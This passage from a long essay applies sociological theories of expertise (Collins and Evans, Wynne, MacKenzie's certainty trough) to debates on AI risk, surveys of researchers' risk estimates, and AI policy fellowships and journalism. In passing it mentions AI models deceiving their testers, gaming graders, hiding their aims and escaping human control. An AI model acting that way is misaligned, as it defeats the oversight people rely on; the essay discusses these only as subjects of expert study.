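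They are less convincing when they say that colleagues led by Jasanoff and Wynne supported the parents who blamed the MMR vaccine. Their evidence is mainly their own experience of the debates, including Evans's notes from a 2008 workshop at which Wynne said the parents were asking "relevant questions" that others had unreasonably dismissed. Someone can believe that and still accept the epidemiologists' answer, and Wynne's argument depends on this distinction between the questions and the answer. But the case also exposes a gap in his position. Once everyone has agreed to ask whether the vaccine causes autism, somebody has to answer, and a universal right to discuss what matters does not determine whom a minister should consult.

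Wynne's point about framing withstands the reply better, as an example that Collins and colleagues themselves discuss shows. In Flint, Michigan, the engineer Marc Edwards concluded that river water was leaching lead from the city's pipes, and the city changed its supply. Shobita Parthasarathy, a critic of Collins and colleagues, argues that his focus on lead kept him from appreciating other problems, such as Legionnaires' disease. In reply, they emphasise the good he did and say that someone who had understood the community better would have dealt with every complaint. His work certainly helped the residents. But even though he was an able scientist on their side, his speciality seems to have narrowed his view of the problem.

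### Interactional expertise "lite"

Some philosophers accept that a theory of expertise is worth having but object to parts of this one. Mads Goddiksen argued in 2014 that Collins and Evans had not defined contributory and interactional expertise clearly enough. He also challenged their claim that talk is parasitic on practice, so that a person's command of a field's language would deteriorate or drift without regular contact with people who do the work. In their 2015 reply, Collins and Evans called his challenge unconvincing but admitted that the idea needs testing. They also described the relationship between the two kinds of expertise as "unsatisfactory" and said they could not resolve all the problems. Goddiksen's criticism therefore holds at least in part, and it matters most for fields such as alignment theory, where the work is largely talk.

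Kathryn Plaisance and Eric Kennedy, also writing in 2014, wanted a broader notion of interactional expertise. They thought Collins and Evans had made it needlessly hard to qualify for, which excluded some of the people it was supposed to include. They argued that passing for a member of a specialist community is only one of several useful ways to engage with it. Someone might be good at carrying ideas between two groups, for example.

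Collins and Evans fear that this would produce "interactional expertise lite", which would let people claim a place in a technical debate by invoking the term, without first showing that they understood the subject. They accept that go-betweens can have special skills, but regard studying go-betweens as separate from defining interactional expertise.

A broader notion of expertise does risk admitting everybody, but it need not. A government could test a go-between by asking engineers and nurses whether each group recognised its own views in that person's account. Passing would show that the go-between can explain a dispute between the two groups, but not that they can settle it. Collins and Evans are right to want a harder test for settling disputes.

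### Drawing lines around AI

Sociologists use Thomas Gieryn's term "boundary work" for drawing lines between real experts and pretenders in order to gain authority. *Boundary work*, a short account of this research, says that circumstances and strategy separate science from non-science, rather than any essential feature of its methods. *Contested Boundaries in Policy-Relevant Science* describes scientists, officials and interest groups all doing boundary work in American regulation, since each has a stake in who interprets the evidence. Epstein used the term against the Third Wave in a 2011 response, *Misguided boundary work in studies of expertise*.

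AI has plenty of examples of boundary work. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI, left the company after a dispute over a paper about the dangers of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, and Google said she had resigned. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper fell short of the company's standard for publication because it ignored too much relevant research. An academic conference accepted the paper a few months later. Boundary work does not require bad faith, and Dean may have meant what he said, but he was applying a test of scientific quality on behalf of a company whose products the paper criticised.

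People who warn of extinction also decide who counts as an expert. When the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement in 2023, it listed the signatories as either "AI scientists" or "other notable figures". Readers could infer from the first label whose names should carry weight, but not how many of those scientists had ever studied loss of control. Galanos's interviewees made a similar distinction when they blamed famous outsiders for the public's idea of AI.

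From the other side, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed academic writing on existential risk and judged much of it speculative. They searched two databases of scholarly journals in September 2024 and found 233 entries, keeping 81 after removing duplicates and papers that did not fit. Some of these papers defined a dangerous AI as one that becomes sentient, and one predicted that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality. Few discussed who owns the infrastructure or how much power the large companies have.

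These are fair criticisms of those papers. However, Bareis and colleagues chose the databases because indexed journals have strict standards, although they noted that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. They searched for phrases such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", which need not appear in a report of an experiment on how a model games its grader. Their method was therefore likely to miss much of the technical work that alignment researchers consider their best. They also wrote that these futures can be neither proved nor disproved. That is true of a takeover in the distant future, but the experiments on OpenAI's o3 have since tested one step in the argument.

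Governments draw a line between experts and others when they decide whom to invite. Britain's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, focused on the most advanced models, including the risk of losing control of them. More than 100 organisations, including the Trades Union Congress, signed an open letter calling the summit a missed opportunity because it had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. The organisers' choice of topic largely determined the guest list, since they could then argue that a trade unionist has no special knowledge of how to control an advanced model.

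As an example from the United States, Müller and Spielkamp cite a fellowship, funded by Open Philanthropy, that placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's "Insight Forums" on AI. They call this a direct channel of influence. The placement shows that the funder had access, but not what the staff member advised or whether anyone was invited to the forums as a result. Union and civil rights leaders attended the first forum alongside the heads of technology companies.

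### Two questions about AI

Suppose a minister can fund only one committee on the dangers of AI. If the committee must assess whether AI could escape human control, it will need people who know how training shapes a model's aims, alignment researchers who have thought about how a model might deceive its testers, and computer security specialists. A caseworker who has seen an algorithm wrongly cut people's benefits will have little to add.

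If the question is who is harmed by AI now, the caseworker becomes one of the most useful people to ask, along with lawyers who handle discrimination claims and researchers who have tested these systems in use. An alignment researcher may understand the model better than any of them and still not know what happens when a claimant phones to complain.

Research on AI in use supports this second list. Dandurand, Claveau and colleagues (2020), in *AI Like Any Other Technology*, spent 18 months with a humanitarian organisation that was building an AI-powered mapping system. Drawing on Collins and Evans, they argue that engineers often misjudge what a technology will change because they lack expertise in the place where people will use it. AlgorithmWatch found a similar gap when it studied chatbots during regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland. The companies' safeguards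 against election misinformation did not properly recognise regional candidates. Someone who follows local politics could spot that quickly, even without knowing anything about neural networks.

A government could reasonably ask both questions, but they conflict when time, money or attention runs short and somebody has to rank them. In 2023 Hinton told an interviewer that the concerns Gebru and others had raised were less "existentially serious" than the prospect of machines taking over. Gebru and her co-authors had already warned that talk of an AI apocalypse distracted from current harms, and had said that the people suffering them should have a say.

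Part of this disagreement is about values. Müller and Spielkamp object to multiplying a small chance of extinction by the enormous number of people who might live in future, which makes almost any chance of extinction outweigh almost any present injustice. They add that the probabilities come from polls of experts' opinions, not from observed frequencies. Technical expertise cannot determine how much a possible person in a thousand years matters compared with a claimant today.

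But the argument applies only to people who think the danger is remote or who rest their case on distant generations. Christiano spoke of a high risk within three years. If he is roughly right, the claimant is among the people at risk. Calling takeover a long-term concern assumes that Christiano is wrong about how AI systems are developing, and that judgment requires the first committee's expertise. Likewise, saying that present harms are minor and easily fixed is a claim about welfare offices and courts, and requires the second committee's expertise. Each side is most likely to go beyond its own expertise when it ranks the other's problem below its own.

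Müller and Spielkamp do something similar. They suggest that human rights violations could erode democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against existential threats, and they call this route to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI. They may be right, but they don't measure the likelihood of either, and they had just criticised other people for false precision about the future.

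### Does target expertise answer Wynne?

Collins and colleagues introduced target expertise long after the exchange of 2003. They let citizens choose the problems and experts choose only the skills, which in principle gives Wynne much of what he asked for. Citizens may decide that harm to benefit claimants matters more than loss of control, and they need no qualification in machine learning to take part in that decision.

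Wynne rejects the division between technical and political questions. He argues that some public concerns are about science, including scientists' exaggeration of what they can predict, so sending those concerns to a separate political forum lets the scientists avoid them. He also says that officials decide how to frame the issue during the technical work and then present the result as pure science. Collins and Evans would call that an abuse and say it should stop. That is sensible, but people have to notice the abuse first, and they usually do so when someone outside the committee complains.

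The harder cases are those in which the question looks settled but is not. Engineers may understand "Is this AI system safe?" as being about whether the model will follow instructions under attack, while nurses may understand it as being about what happens on a ward when the system is wrong at three in the morning. Whoever lists the skills needed to answer the question has chosen between these meanings, even if they believe they have made only a technical choice. The official scientists in Cumbria did the same. Target expertise gives critics a useful name for that mistake but does not stop the same people from repeating it, so it answers Wynne only when everybody already agrees on what the question means.

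A government could find out how often that happens by giving the same one-line question about an AI system to a group of machine learning researchers and a group of people who work with the system or are affected by its decisions, and asking each group to list the skills needed to answer it. If the lists largely matched, choosing the target expertise would be a technical matter, as Collins and colleagues take it to be. If the lists differed, officials would know before appointing anyone that they still had a political decision to make.

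## Whether people further from AI research are more certain about its risks

The case for trusting the people who build AI systems rests partly on the idea that daily work with a technology teaches people what they don't know about it. If so, engineers who train models should be more careful when they judge the dangers than managers, officials and the public, who see only the results. Sociologists looked for this pattern in other technologies long before the current debate about AI, and they disagreed about how certainty varies with distance from the research.

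### Missiles and climate models

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the guidance of American nuclear missiles for *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). The engineers who designed and tested the guidance systems had moderate doubts about the missiles' accuracy, because they knew the assumptions behind the figures. For example, test missiles flew from California across the Pacific, but in a war missiles would have flown over the Arctic. Managers and officers who were committed to the missiles but took the engineers' figures on trust had the fewest doubts. They mostly saw a single number, the radius within which half the warheads should land. People who opposed the missiles, or favoured a rival weapon such as the manned bomber, had the most doubts, since they had reason to look for weaknesses.

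A graph of uncertainty against distance therefore starts fairly high, drops, and then climbs above where it began. MacKenzie called the low stretch the certainty trough. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) cites several studies that suggest this pattern, but the curve is a sketch rather than a plot of measurements.

Collins had earlier proposed a simpler idea, that "distance lends enchantment". He and Trevor Pinch explain in *The Golem at Large* that scientific and technological debates look much more straightforward from far away. Researchers see the failed runs and the disagreements over how to interpret a result. Their papers leave out most of this and newspapers leave out nearly all the rest, so certainty should rise steadily with distance. Anthropic's August risk report was firmer in its public version than in its private one, which fits this account.

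The two accounts agree about engineers and managers but not about outsiders. Collins expects outsiders to be the most certain, while MacKenzie expects those who distrust the technology to be the least certain. They disagree partly because "uncertainty" can refer to different things. MacKenzie meant doubt that the missiles worked as their makers said, and a bomber enthusiast could have been quite sure that they didn't. Similarly, someone convinced that AI will kill everyone gravely doubts the companies' assurances but is certain of the danger. The useful comparison for AI risk is how sure people are of their own estimate of the danger, whether high or low.

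The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen, who did fieldwork among American climate modellers in the 1990s, questioned the near end of MacKenzie's curve. *Seductive Simulations?* (2005) argues that the people who build a model are not always its best judges. Some modellers had spent so long with their simulations that they slipped into talking about the output as if it were the real atmosphere. They could also oversell their models in public, because their careers and funding depended on them. Meteorologists who worked mainly with observations were sometimes quicker to see the faults. Each modeller also writes only one part of a model and relies on other people's work for the rest, so the same person is both a producer and a user.

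Both of Lahsen's points also apply to AI companies. Galanos's interviewees admitted exaggerating to win funding, and an engineer who prepares training data has to take colleagues' safety tests largely on trust.

### What a median hides

A high estimate, a confident estimate and strong language are easy to confuse. In September 2026, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), Christiano used strong language without giving a number when he spoke of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". His "coin flip" two months later was a high estimate, but it was also the least certain answer possible to a yes-or-no question. LeCun's "preposterously ridiculous" was equally strong language for a very low estimate, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists as below 0.01 per cent.

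Even a numerical estimate does not show how firmly someone holds it. Two people may both put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 per cent, though one expects never to change their mind and the other admits that next month's experiment could move them to 1 or to 50. Surveys usually report only the median, the middle answer, which can hide this difference completely. In the invented figures below, the five members of each group give their best estimate of the chance of a catastrophe and then say how far a year of new research might move it.

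| | Best estimates | Median | How far each member thinks a year of research might move them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2%, 5%, 10%, 30%, 60% | 10% | 1 point either way |
| Group B | 8%, 9%, 10%, 11%, 12% | 10% | Anywhere from 1% to 50% |

Group A is more certain than Group B, though both would be reported as putting the risk at 10 per cent. Members of Group A disagree with one another, but each is almost sure of being right, while members of Group B agree on a number in which none of them has much confidence. The spread of answers could therefore mislead a reader into thinking Group A was less certain. MacKenzie and Collins were writing about the doubts that people have, so a test of either account needs data like those in the last column.

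### What AI researchers have answered

No large survey of AI researchers seems to have published a breakdown of certainty about risk by distance from AI research, though several include useful data. For example, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, who together put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity at about one in three.

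The research group AI Impacts later ran much larger surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey, run in the autumn of 2023, of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Different respondents saw different wordings of the question about extinction. One version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. Half of them said 5 per cent or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27 per cent. Across the different wordings, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a one-in-ten chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The familiar "5 per cent" is therefore a poor summary of what AI researchers thought,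 even in 2023.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that AI Impacts left the main conferences on AI and ethics out of its sample. She ignored her own invitation, and suspects that the people who reply to such emails are more junior or keener to be heard. That could bias the estimates in either direction, and nobody can tell which without knowing what the people missing from the sample would have said.

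In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking researchers for the probability of extinction. They think the question treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and conceals how much their views vary and how unsure they are. In June and July 2024, they invited 99,516 authors of AI papers to take a survey and analysed 4,260 replies, 77 per cent of them from people in universities or research organisations. The survey asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and they sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6 per cent. Existential risk accounted for 3.4 per cent, and alignment and control for another 4 per cent.

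The replies show that extinction is not the main worry of most AI researchers. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts figures, because someone who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance can still worry more about fraud or unemployment, which are already happening. The replies also came from a summer when AI systems could do far less than they can now.

O'Donovan and colleagues cite MacKenzie and conclude that distance lends enchantment in AI, meaning that the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain. But they measured how much answers varied between respondents, not how certain each respondent was. Their respondents could be like Group A, each sure of a different worry. Asked whether artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental tasks, is inevitable, 51 per cent agreed, 24 per cent disagreed and 25 per cent chose neither. Only the last group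 looks undecided, and some of them may have chosen neither because they disliked the question.

Where the survey allows a comparison, the public tends to express more doubt than researchers do. O'Donovan and colleagues asked what AI companies should be allowed to use as training data, and 5 per cent of researchers answered "don't know", compared with 25 per cent of the British public in an earlier poll. On whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits, 96 per cent of researchers gave a view, compared with 85 per cent of the public in a government survey. These results are some evidence against the idea that people far from a technology are the most certain about it, although the questions are mostly about values and "don't know" may mean that someone has never thought about the subject.

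A survey by Luye Bao and colleagues, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, sorted 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by how they saw AI's risks and benefits:

| Outlook | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

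The scientists were twice as likely to be ambivalent, but this doesn't necessarily mean that knowing the subject well made them doubtful, since a person can be certain both that AI will cure diseases and that it will wreck elections. The public's most common outlook was the ambiguous one, which sounds more like having no settled view.

O'Donovan and colleagues found that AI researchers in firms were more likely than those elsewhere to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. This could reflect better judgement, since leading models come from firms and their researchers are closer to the work. It could equally reflect the certainty trough, since firms also employ the people most committed to the technology. Similar proportions of respondents in all sectors agreed that computer scientists are the best placed to understand the risks. The project's fuller report, *Visions, values,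 voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), adds that researchers tend to attribute the public's attitudes to a lack of knowledge.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the newest large expert panel, which was asked about catastrophes milder than extinction, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In late 2025, 272 international experts judged that, if things carried on as usual, 18 of 24 listed risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. With practical safeguards, the number fell to five, including power centralisation and weapons and cyberattacks. Hurricane Katrina would have passed the financial threshold, so comparing these figures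 with the 5 per cent for extinction would not show that experts have become more alarmed. Delphi rounds also tend to draw answers together, so agreement at the end is weak evidence that the experts were sure at the start.

### Developers, managers and policy staff

The evidence about people who work at the leading AI companies is mostly individual statements, and reporters pick the striking ones. In September 2026 a researcher who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Days later a senior safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 per cent, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Someone who privately thought the chance was 12 per cent could say "more than 10 per cent", as could someone who thought it was 80,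 so the statement doesn't show how certain the speaker was.

MacKenzie's account predicts that managers will be the least troubled by doubt. The heads of AI companies don't fit this well. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have given p(doom) estimates of about 10 to 25 per cent in interviews while continuing to build AI. Estimates in that range suggest they still have doubts, and Amodei has since called for a slower pace. But he was a researcher before he was an executive, and a chief executive is a poor stand-in for the investors, salespeople and product managers who rely on other people's reports about what the models do. Those groups are the closest match to MacKenzie's officers, and there seems to be no good survey of what they believe.

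*The AI Risk Spectrum* also lists estimates by well-known individuals, though they were not all estimating the same outcome. The most certain estimates, those nearest to 0 or 100 per cent, come from LeCun, who builds neural networks, and from Roman Yampolskiy (99.9 per cent) and Eliezer Yudkowsky (over 95), who have spent their careers on the theory of AI's dangers. If working closely with the technology made people less certain, LeCun's estimate should be near those of his fellow Turing Award winners, Bengio (20 per cent) and Hinton (10 to 20).

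The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security experts it surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership. According to the institute's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 93 per cent of respondents had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and almost half of those with government experience had served in the Defense Department. But their answers depend on both how likely they think a catastrophe is and how much risk they would accept, so an official who thinks catastrophe very unlikely but refuses to run even that risk gives the same answer as one who expects it.

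The Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 foreign policy experts what AI would look like by 2035. They disagreed about almost everything except governance, which more than 80 per cent expected to be fragmented. Only 5 per cent thought domestic institutions would keep up. The experts therefore agreed most about the subject closest to their own work, which neither MacKenzie nor Collins would lead anyone to expect. Agreement isn't the same as certainty, but the result is at least a reason to doubt that distance from a subject always makes people agree about it.

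### The public

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, in which 53 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Because this figure combines "somewhat" and "very", it doesn't show how many respondents were convinced rather than just worried.

Sputnik's *民調：大多數美國人認為人工智能毀滅人類的風險真實存在* (2026) reports a poll that offered finer choices, which Public First ran online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. Seventeen per cent of Americans thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 46 per cent saw a large or moderate risk, 15 per cent a small one and 7 per cent none. The remaining 15 per cent could not answer. About a quarter therefore chose one of the two extremes. The Anthropic researchers' warnings were in the news that week, and some respondents may have been repeating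 them.

Other polls asked what should happen. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five differently worded national polls from 2026, in which 55 to 77 per cent of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. AI researchers may hold similar views. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of them favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. None of these results measures certainty, because people can want to slow down either because they are sure that AI is dangerous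 or because they are not sure that it is safe.

At least one audience outside the profession has answered the AI Impacts question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard, attendees' mean answer was 50.5 per cent and their median was in the band from 40 to 60. That is about ten times the AI researchers' median. The comparison is rough, because the audience had chosen to come to a talk about AI risk, the wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced a great deal since 2023. The attendees' estimate is high but may not be confident, since some people say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they have no idea.

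On this evidence, people far from AI research often give higher estimates of the danger than researchers do. The evidence doesn't show that they are more certain of their estimates, and their "don't know" answers suggest that many are no more certain than researchers.

### Close to what?

MacKenzie's engineers built the guidance systems and also produced the evidence about their accuracy, so he could place everyone on a single scale. In AI, different people often do these two jobs. An engineer who works on speeding up training runs is as close to the models as anyone, but may never have tested whether a model seeks reward or hides its aims. A nonprofit researcher who studies reward-seeking may never have trained a large model.

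MacKenzie measured closeness by whether people produce the knowledge in question. For the likelihood of an AI takeover, alignment researchers and evaluators come nearest to doing that. The engineer who makes training faster then belongs with the officers who took the accuracy figures on trust. The builders' claim to a better sense of what is uncertain therefore fails for a large part of their workforce, though it survives for those who also run safety experiments. The engineer could fairly answer that alignment theorists are far from the machines they write about, and that this kind of distance also produces false certainty.

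People can be committed to the belief that AI is dangerous as well as to AI itself. Campaigners and donors who accept alignment researchers' arguments without doing any of the research themselves might form a second trough, with the fewest doubts about the danger. MacKenzie's explanation, that users receive the conclusion without the assumptions behind it, applies to these campaigners and donors as well as it does to investors.

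A single survey could settle most of this. It would put one question, with a defined outcome and a date, to random samples of staff at the leading AI companies, academic machine learning researchers, alignment researchers, investors, officials and the public. Respondents could answer "don't know", or give a best estimate and say how far a year of new research might move it. They would also report how many hours a week they spend training models and how many studying the risks, and whether their income depends on AI or on concern about it. If Collins is right, these ranges should narrow steadily from the researchers to the public. If MacKenzie is right, they should be narrowest among investors and others who are committed but do no research. To test Lahsen's point, the organisers could tell a random half of the company staff that their answers would appear under their names, and see whether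 those people claimed more certainty.

The survey should also include questions about AI that will have answers within six months, such as how the next models will score on a particular safety test, because an engineer who gives a wide range may know how hard prediction is or may just know little about the subject. The builders' claim would be stronger if their ranges were wider than other people's on questions where everyone's best guesses were poor, and narrower on questions where the builders' own best guesses were good.

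## Whether policy staff and journalists understand the field or only speak its language

Most people who draft laws on AI or report on it have never trained a model. On Collins and Evans's account, they may still be able to follow the technical arguments, because a person can learn a field's language from the people who practise it. Collins and Evans originally had social scientists and "high level journalists" in mind as people who have the language without the practical skill. But they also count the journalists who took up the MMR scare among those who had strong views and no relevant expertise. A reporter's grasp of a field therefore depends on how much of the job consists of talking to specialists, and for how many years, rather than on the job title.

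### How much conversation is enough

Interactional expertise comes in degrees, and Collins and Evans warn that letting people judge their own is a slippery slope. They want anyone who claims it to state plainly what contact they have had with the specialists. Their examples range from the lifelong immersion of blind people among the sighted, through Collins's ten intense years among physicists, to the one or two years of an ordinary fieldworker. They set no minimum, but they rule out classroom teaching, which makes people experts in science as it is taught in classrooms. On this view, a machine learning course would not be enough, though it would make later conversations more useful.

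Collins and Evans expect most people to admit that they would fail an imitation game. Failing matters only if the questions they couldn't answer bear on the claims they want to make. A congressional aide advising on a bill about safety testing should be able to explain why a model might pass a safety test and still be unsafe, but doesn't need to know how engineers divide a training run among thousands of chips.

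Collins included a harder exercise in his transcript of the argument with Barry Barish about detector noise. He paused where Barish seemed to have won and invited readers to work out the reply. Readers who couldn't had less interactional expertise than he did, even if his clear account of the physics had made them feel they understood it. In a similar exercise for AI, a company might tell a committee that its model passed every test for deception and that its next model will be the same but larger. A good aide would ask whether the company will also change what it rewards during training, because the old results may not carry over if it does.

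The check on publications is harder to apply in AI than in physics. Gravitational-wave physicists largely agreed about which papers to ignore, but machine learning and alignment researchers don't always take the same work seriously, and AI research appears in blog posts and company reports as well as at conferences. An aide who knows only what alignment researchers read, or only what their critics read, has learned only one group's language.

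### Fellowships in Washington

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit in Washington, pays specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies to work in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reports more than 100 fellows and alumni. A job listing at Rutgers gives salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000 and includes the White House and Senate committees among the hosts.

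Fellows first take about ten weeks of part-time, mostly online training. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, Horizon's founder says they learn how the policy world works, who the players are and how to write for policymakers, with guest speakers who have worked in it. Fellows and host organisations then choose one another.

TechCongress is older and covers technology more broadly. Travis Moore, a former House staffer, founded it and raised $8,000 in the first year. QOSHE's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) reports that the program is in its eleventh year and has placed 140 people in congressional offices. Sixteen more arrived in January 2026 for a year on Capitol Hill, starting with three weeks of orientation on how bills become law and how memos shape policy (TechCongress, 2026). The Knight Foundation invested $2.5 million in 2022, according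 to the encyclopedia entry *TechCongress*.

Both organisations mainly teach technical people the language of government. A fellow in a Senate office spends the year talking to legislative staff and has no particular reason to meet AI researchers, so whether the fellow has interactional expertise in AI depends mostly on what they did beforehand. Backgrounds vary a lot, even among people a newspaper could call AI policy fellows. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* introduces the current fellows of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. One wrote a master's thesis on interpretability, worked as an AI engineer at Intel and completed the MATS fellowship in alignment research. Another came from internet policy and privacy groups and the US Senate.

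TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* (2026) lists fellows with backgrounds ranging from data science and defence technology to climate resilience, and includes AI among the subjects they will advise on. A climate specialist who advises on AI is attempting to use what Collins and colleagues call technical referred expertise, which first requires long conversation with AI researchers, and the fellows' three-week orientation on Congress does not provide this.

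Shorter programmes include GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026*, which carries a stipend of $21,000, and a workshop that Horizon co-hosts, advertised in La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026). The company people keep differs as much as the length of stay:

| Who | How long | Mainly in conversation with |
|---|---|---|
| Collins | Ten intense years | Gravitational-wave physicists |
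| An ordinary fieldworker | One or two years | The specialists under study |
| Horizon fellow | One or two years | Officials, congressional staff, think-tank staff |
| TechCongress fellow | One year | Congressional staff |
| GovAI summer fellow | Three months | AI policy researchers |
| Workshop participant | Three days | Senior AI policy staff |

A Horizon fellowship lasts as long as ordinary fieldwork. But fieldworkers spend that time with the people whose language they want to learn, while a Horizon fellow in Congress spends it with people who hope to learn about AI from the fellow.

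The published evaluations measure careers. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, notes that every fellow who had completed the programme stayed in policy or public service. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 35 of its first 130 fellows (27 per cent) became full-time congressional staff. These are good results for organisations that want to supply government with staff, but they don't show whether fellows understood AI better at the end than at the start. Some may understand it less well. Collins missed a change of opinion about detector noise after he stopped going to conferences, and AI is changing faster than detector physics did.

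### Short courses and government institutes

Training for serving officials is usually much shorter. Georgia's state AI office ran workshops in 2025 and held a technology summit that drew 168 people from state agencies and 32 from local governments. State of Georgia's *2025 Year in Review* cites attendance figures and one participant's delighted comment as evidence of success. Horizon also runs a nine-month career accelerator for people who want to enter AI policy. Its optional teaching takes a few hours a week for four to six weeks, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026). Courses like these can help officials use AI tools sensibly or help people find policy jobs, but they are far too short to make anyone fluent in how researchers argue.

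Congress employed its own specialists in the Office of Technology Assessment until it closed the office in 1995. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, argues for rebuilding it. Permanent staff would answer to Congress rather than to a donor, and they could keep the same contacts for decades. They would still need to spend much of that time with AI researchers, because reading papers alone would leave them well informed but without interactional expertise.

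Government AI institutes come closest to the conditions in which Collins learned. The UK AI Security Institute, which grew out of a taskforce launched with £100 million of public money in 2023, employs researchers who test the leading models. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind, and Christiano was head of AI safety at its American counterpart in 2024. A policy official at such an institute can ask a colleague why a test result looks odd, and can keep asking such questions for as long as the job lasts. After several years, some of these officials could well have interactional expertise in evaluating models, though neither government seems to have checked whether they do.

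### Reporters

Zvi Reich, an Israeli scholar of journalism, applied Collins and Evans's idea of interactional expertise to reporters in 2012. Reich called journalism a "bipolar" interactional expertise because reporters have to deal competently with both their sources and their audience. Reporters therefore need some knowledge that many researchers lack, such as which part of a researcher's answer readers will misunderstand.

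Skill at writing for an audience can also hide a lack of understanding. Few readers can tell whether a clear article is right, and a specialist who spots a mistake may not bother to write in. Reporters who move between subjects have to start again with each one, but someone who has covered AI for ten years may have spent more time talking to researchers than any policy fellow has. However, company staff often can't discuss their work freely, so many of those conversations will have been with spokespeople, former employees and academics.

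One sign of a reporter's standing in the field would be that researchers seek the reporter out. *faking versus making*, an essay on Collins's first test, recalls that physicists often came to him for news of what other laboratories were doing. An editor could ask whether AI researchers ever call the newspaper's correspondent for that reason. Researchers have little reason to swap technical gossip with somebody who can't follow it, though such calls aren't proof, since people also call reporters to plant stories.

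The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism trains reporters in AI and pays for early-career journalists to work in established newsrooms, typically for about a year. These journalists should have more contact with researchers than congressional fellows do, because their job is to interview people. But one year is at the bottom of Collins and Evans's range for fieldworkers, and a new reporter spends much of it learning to report.

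### What one community teaches

Supporters of these programmes argue that government lacks people who understand AI and has few ways to recruit them. Horizon's founder told the Chronicle that people used to ask him for advice about policy careers and "there were so few programs I could send them to". The shortage is real, and a fellow who has trained models will often be the only person in the office who has done so.

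Critics are more interested in Horizon's funding. Tax filings record $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. The largest, $11.8 million, came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who are also Open Philanthropy's main donors. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, accuses the AI industry of placing its own staff where they might write the rules for AI, which he calls a conflict of interest. Crozier (2026), in the same newspaper's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, extends the complaint to organisations that warn about AI.

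The argument has since become part of national politics. Forlini (2026) reports in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its donors fund much of the work on AI risk. Critics of the administration call the attack a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

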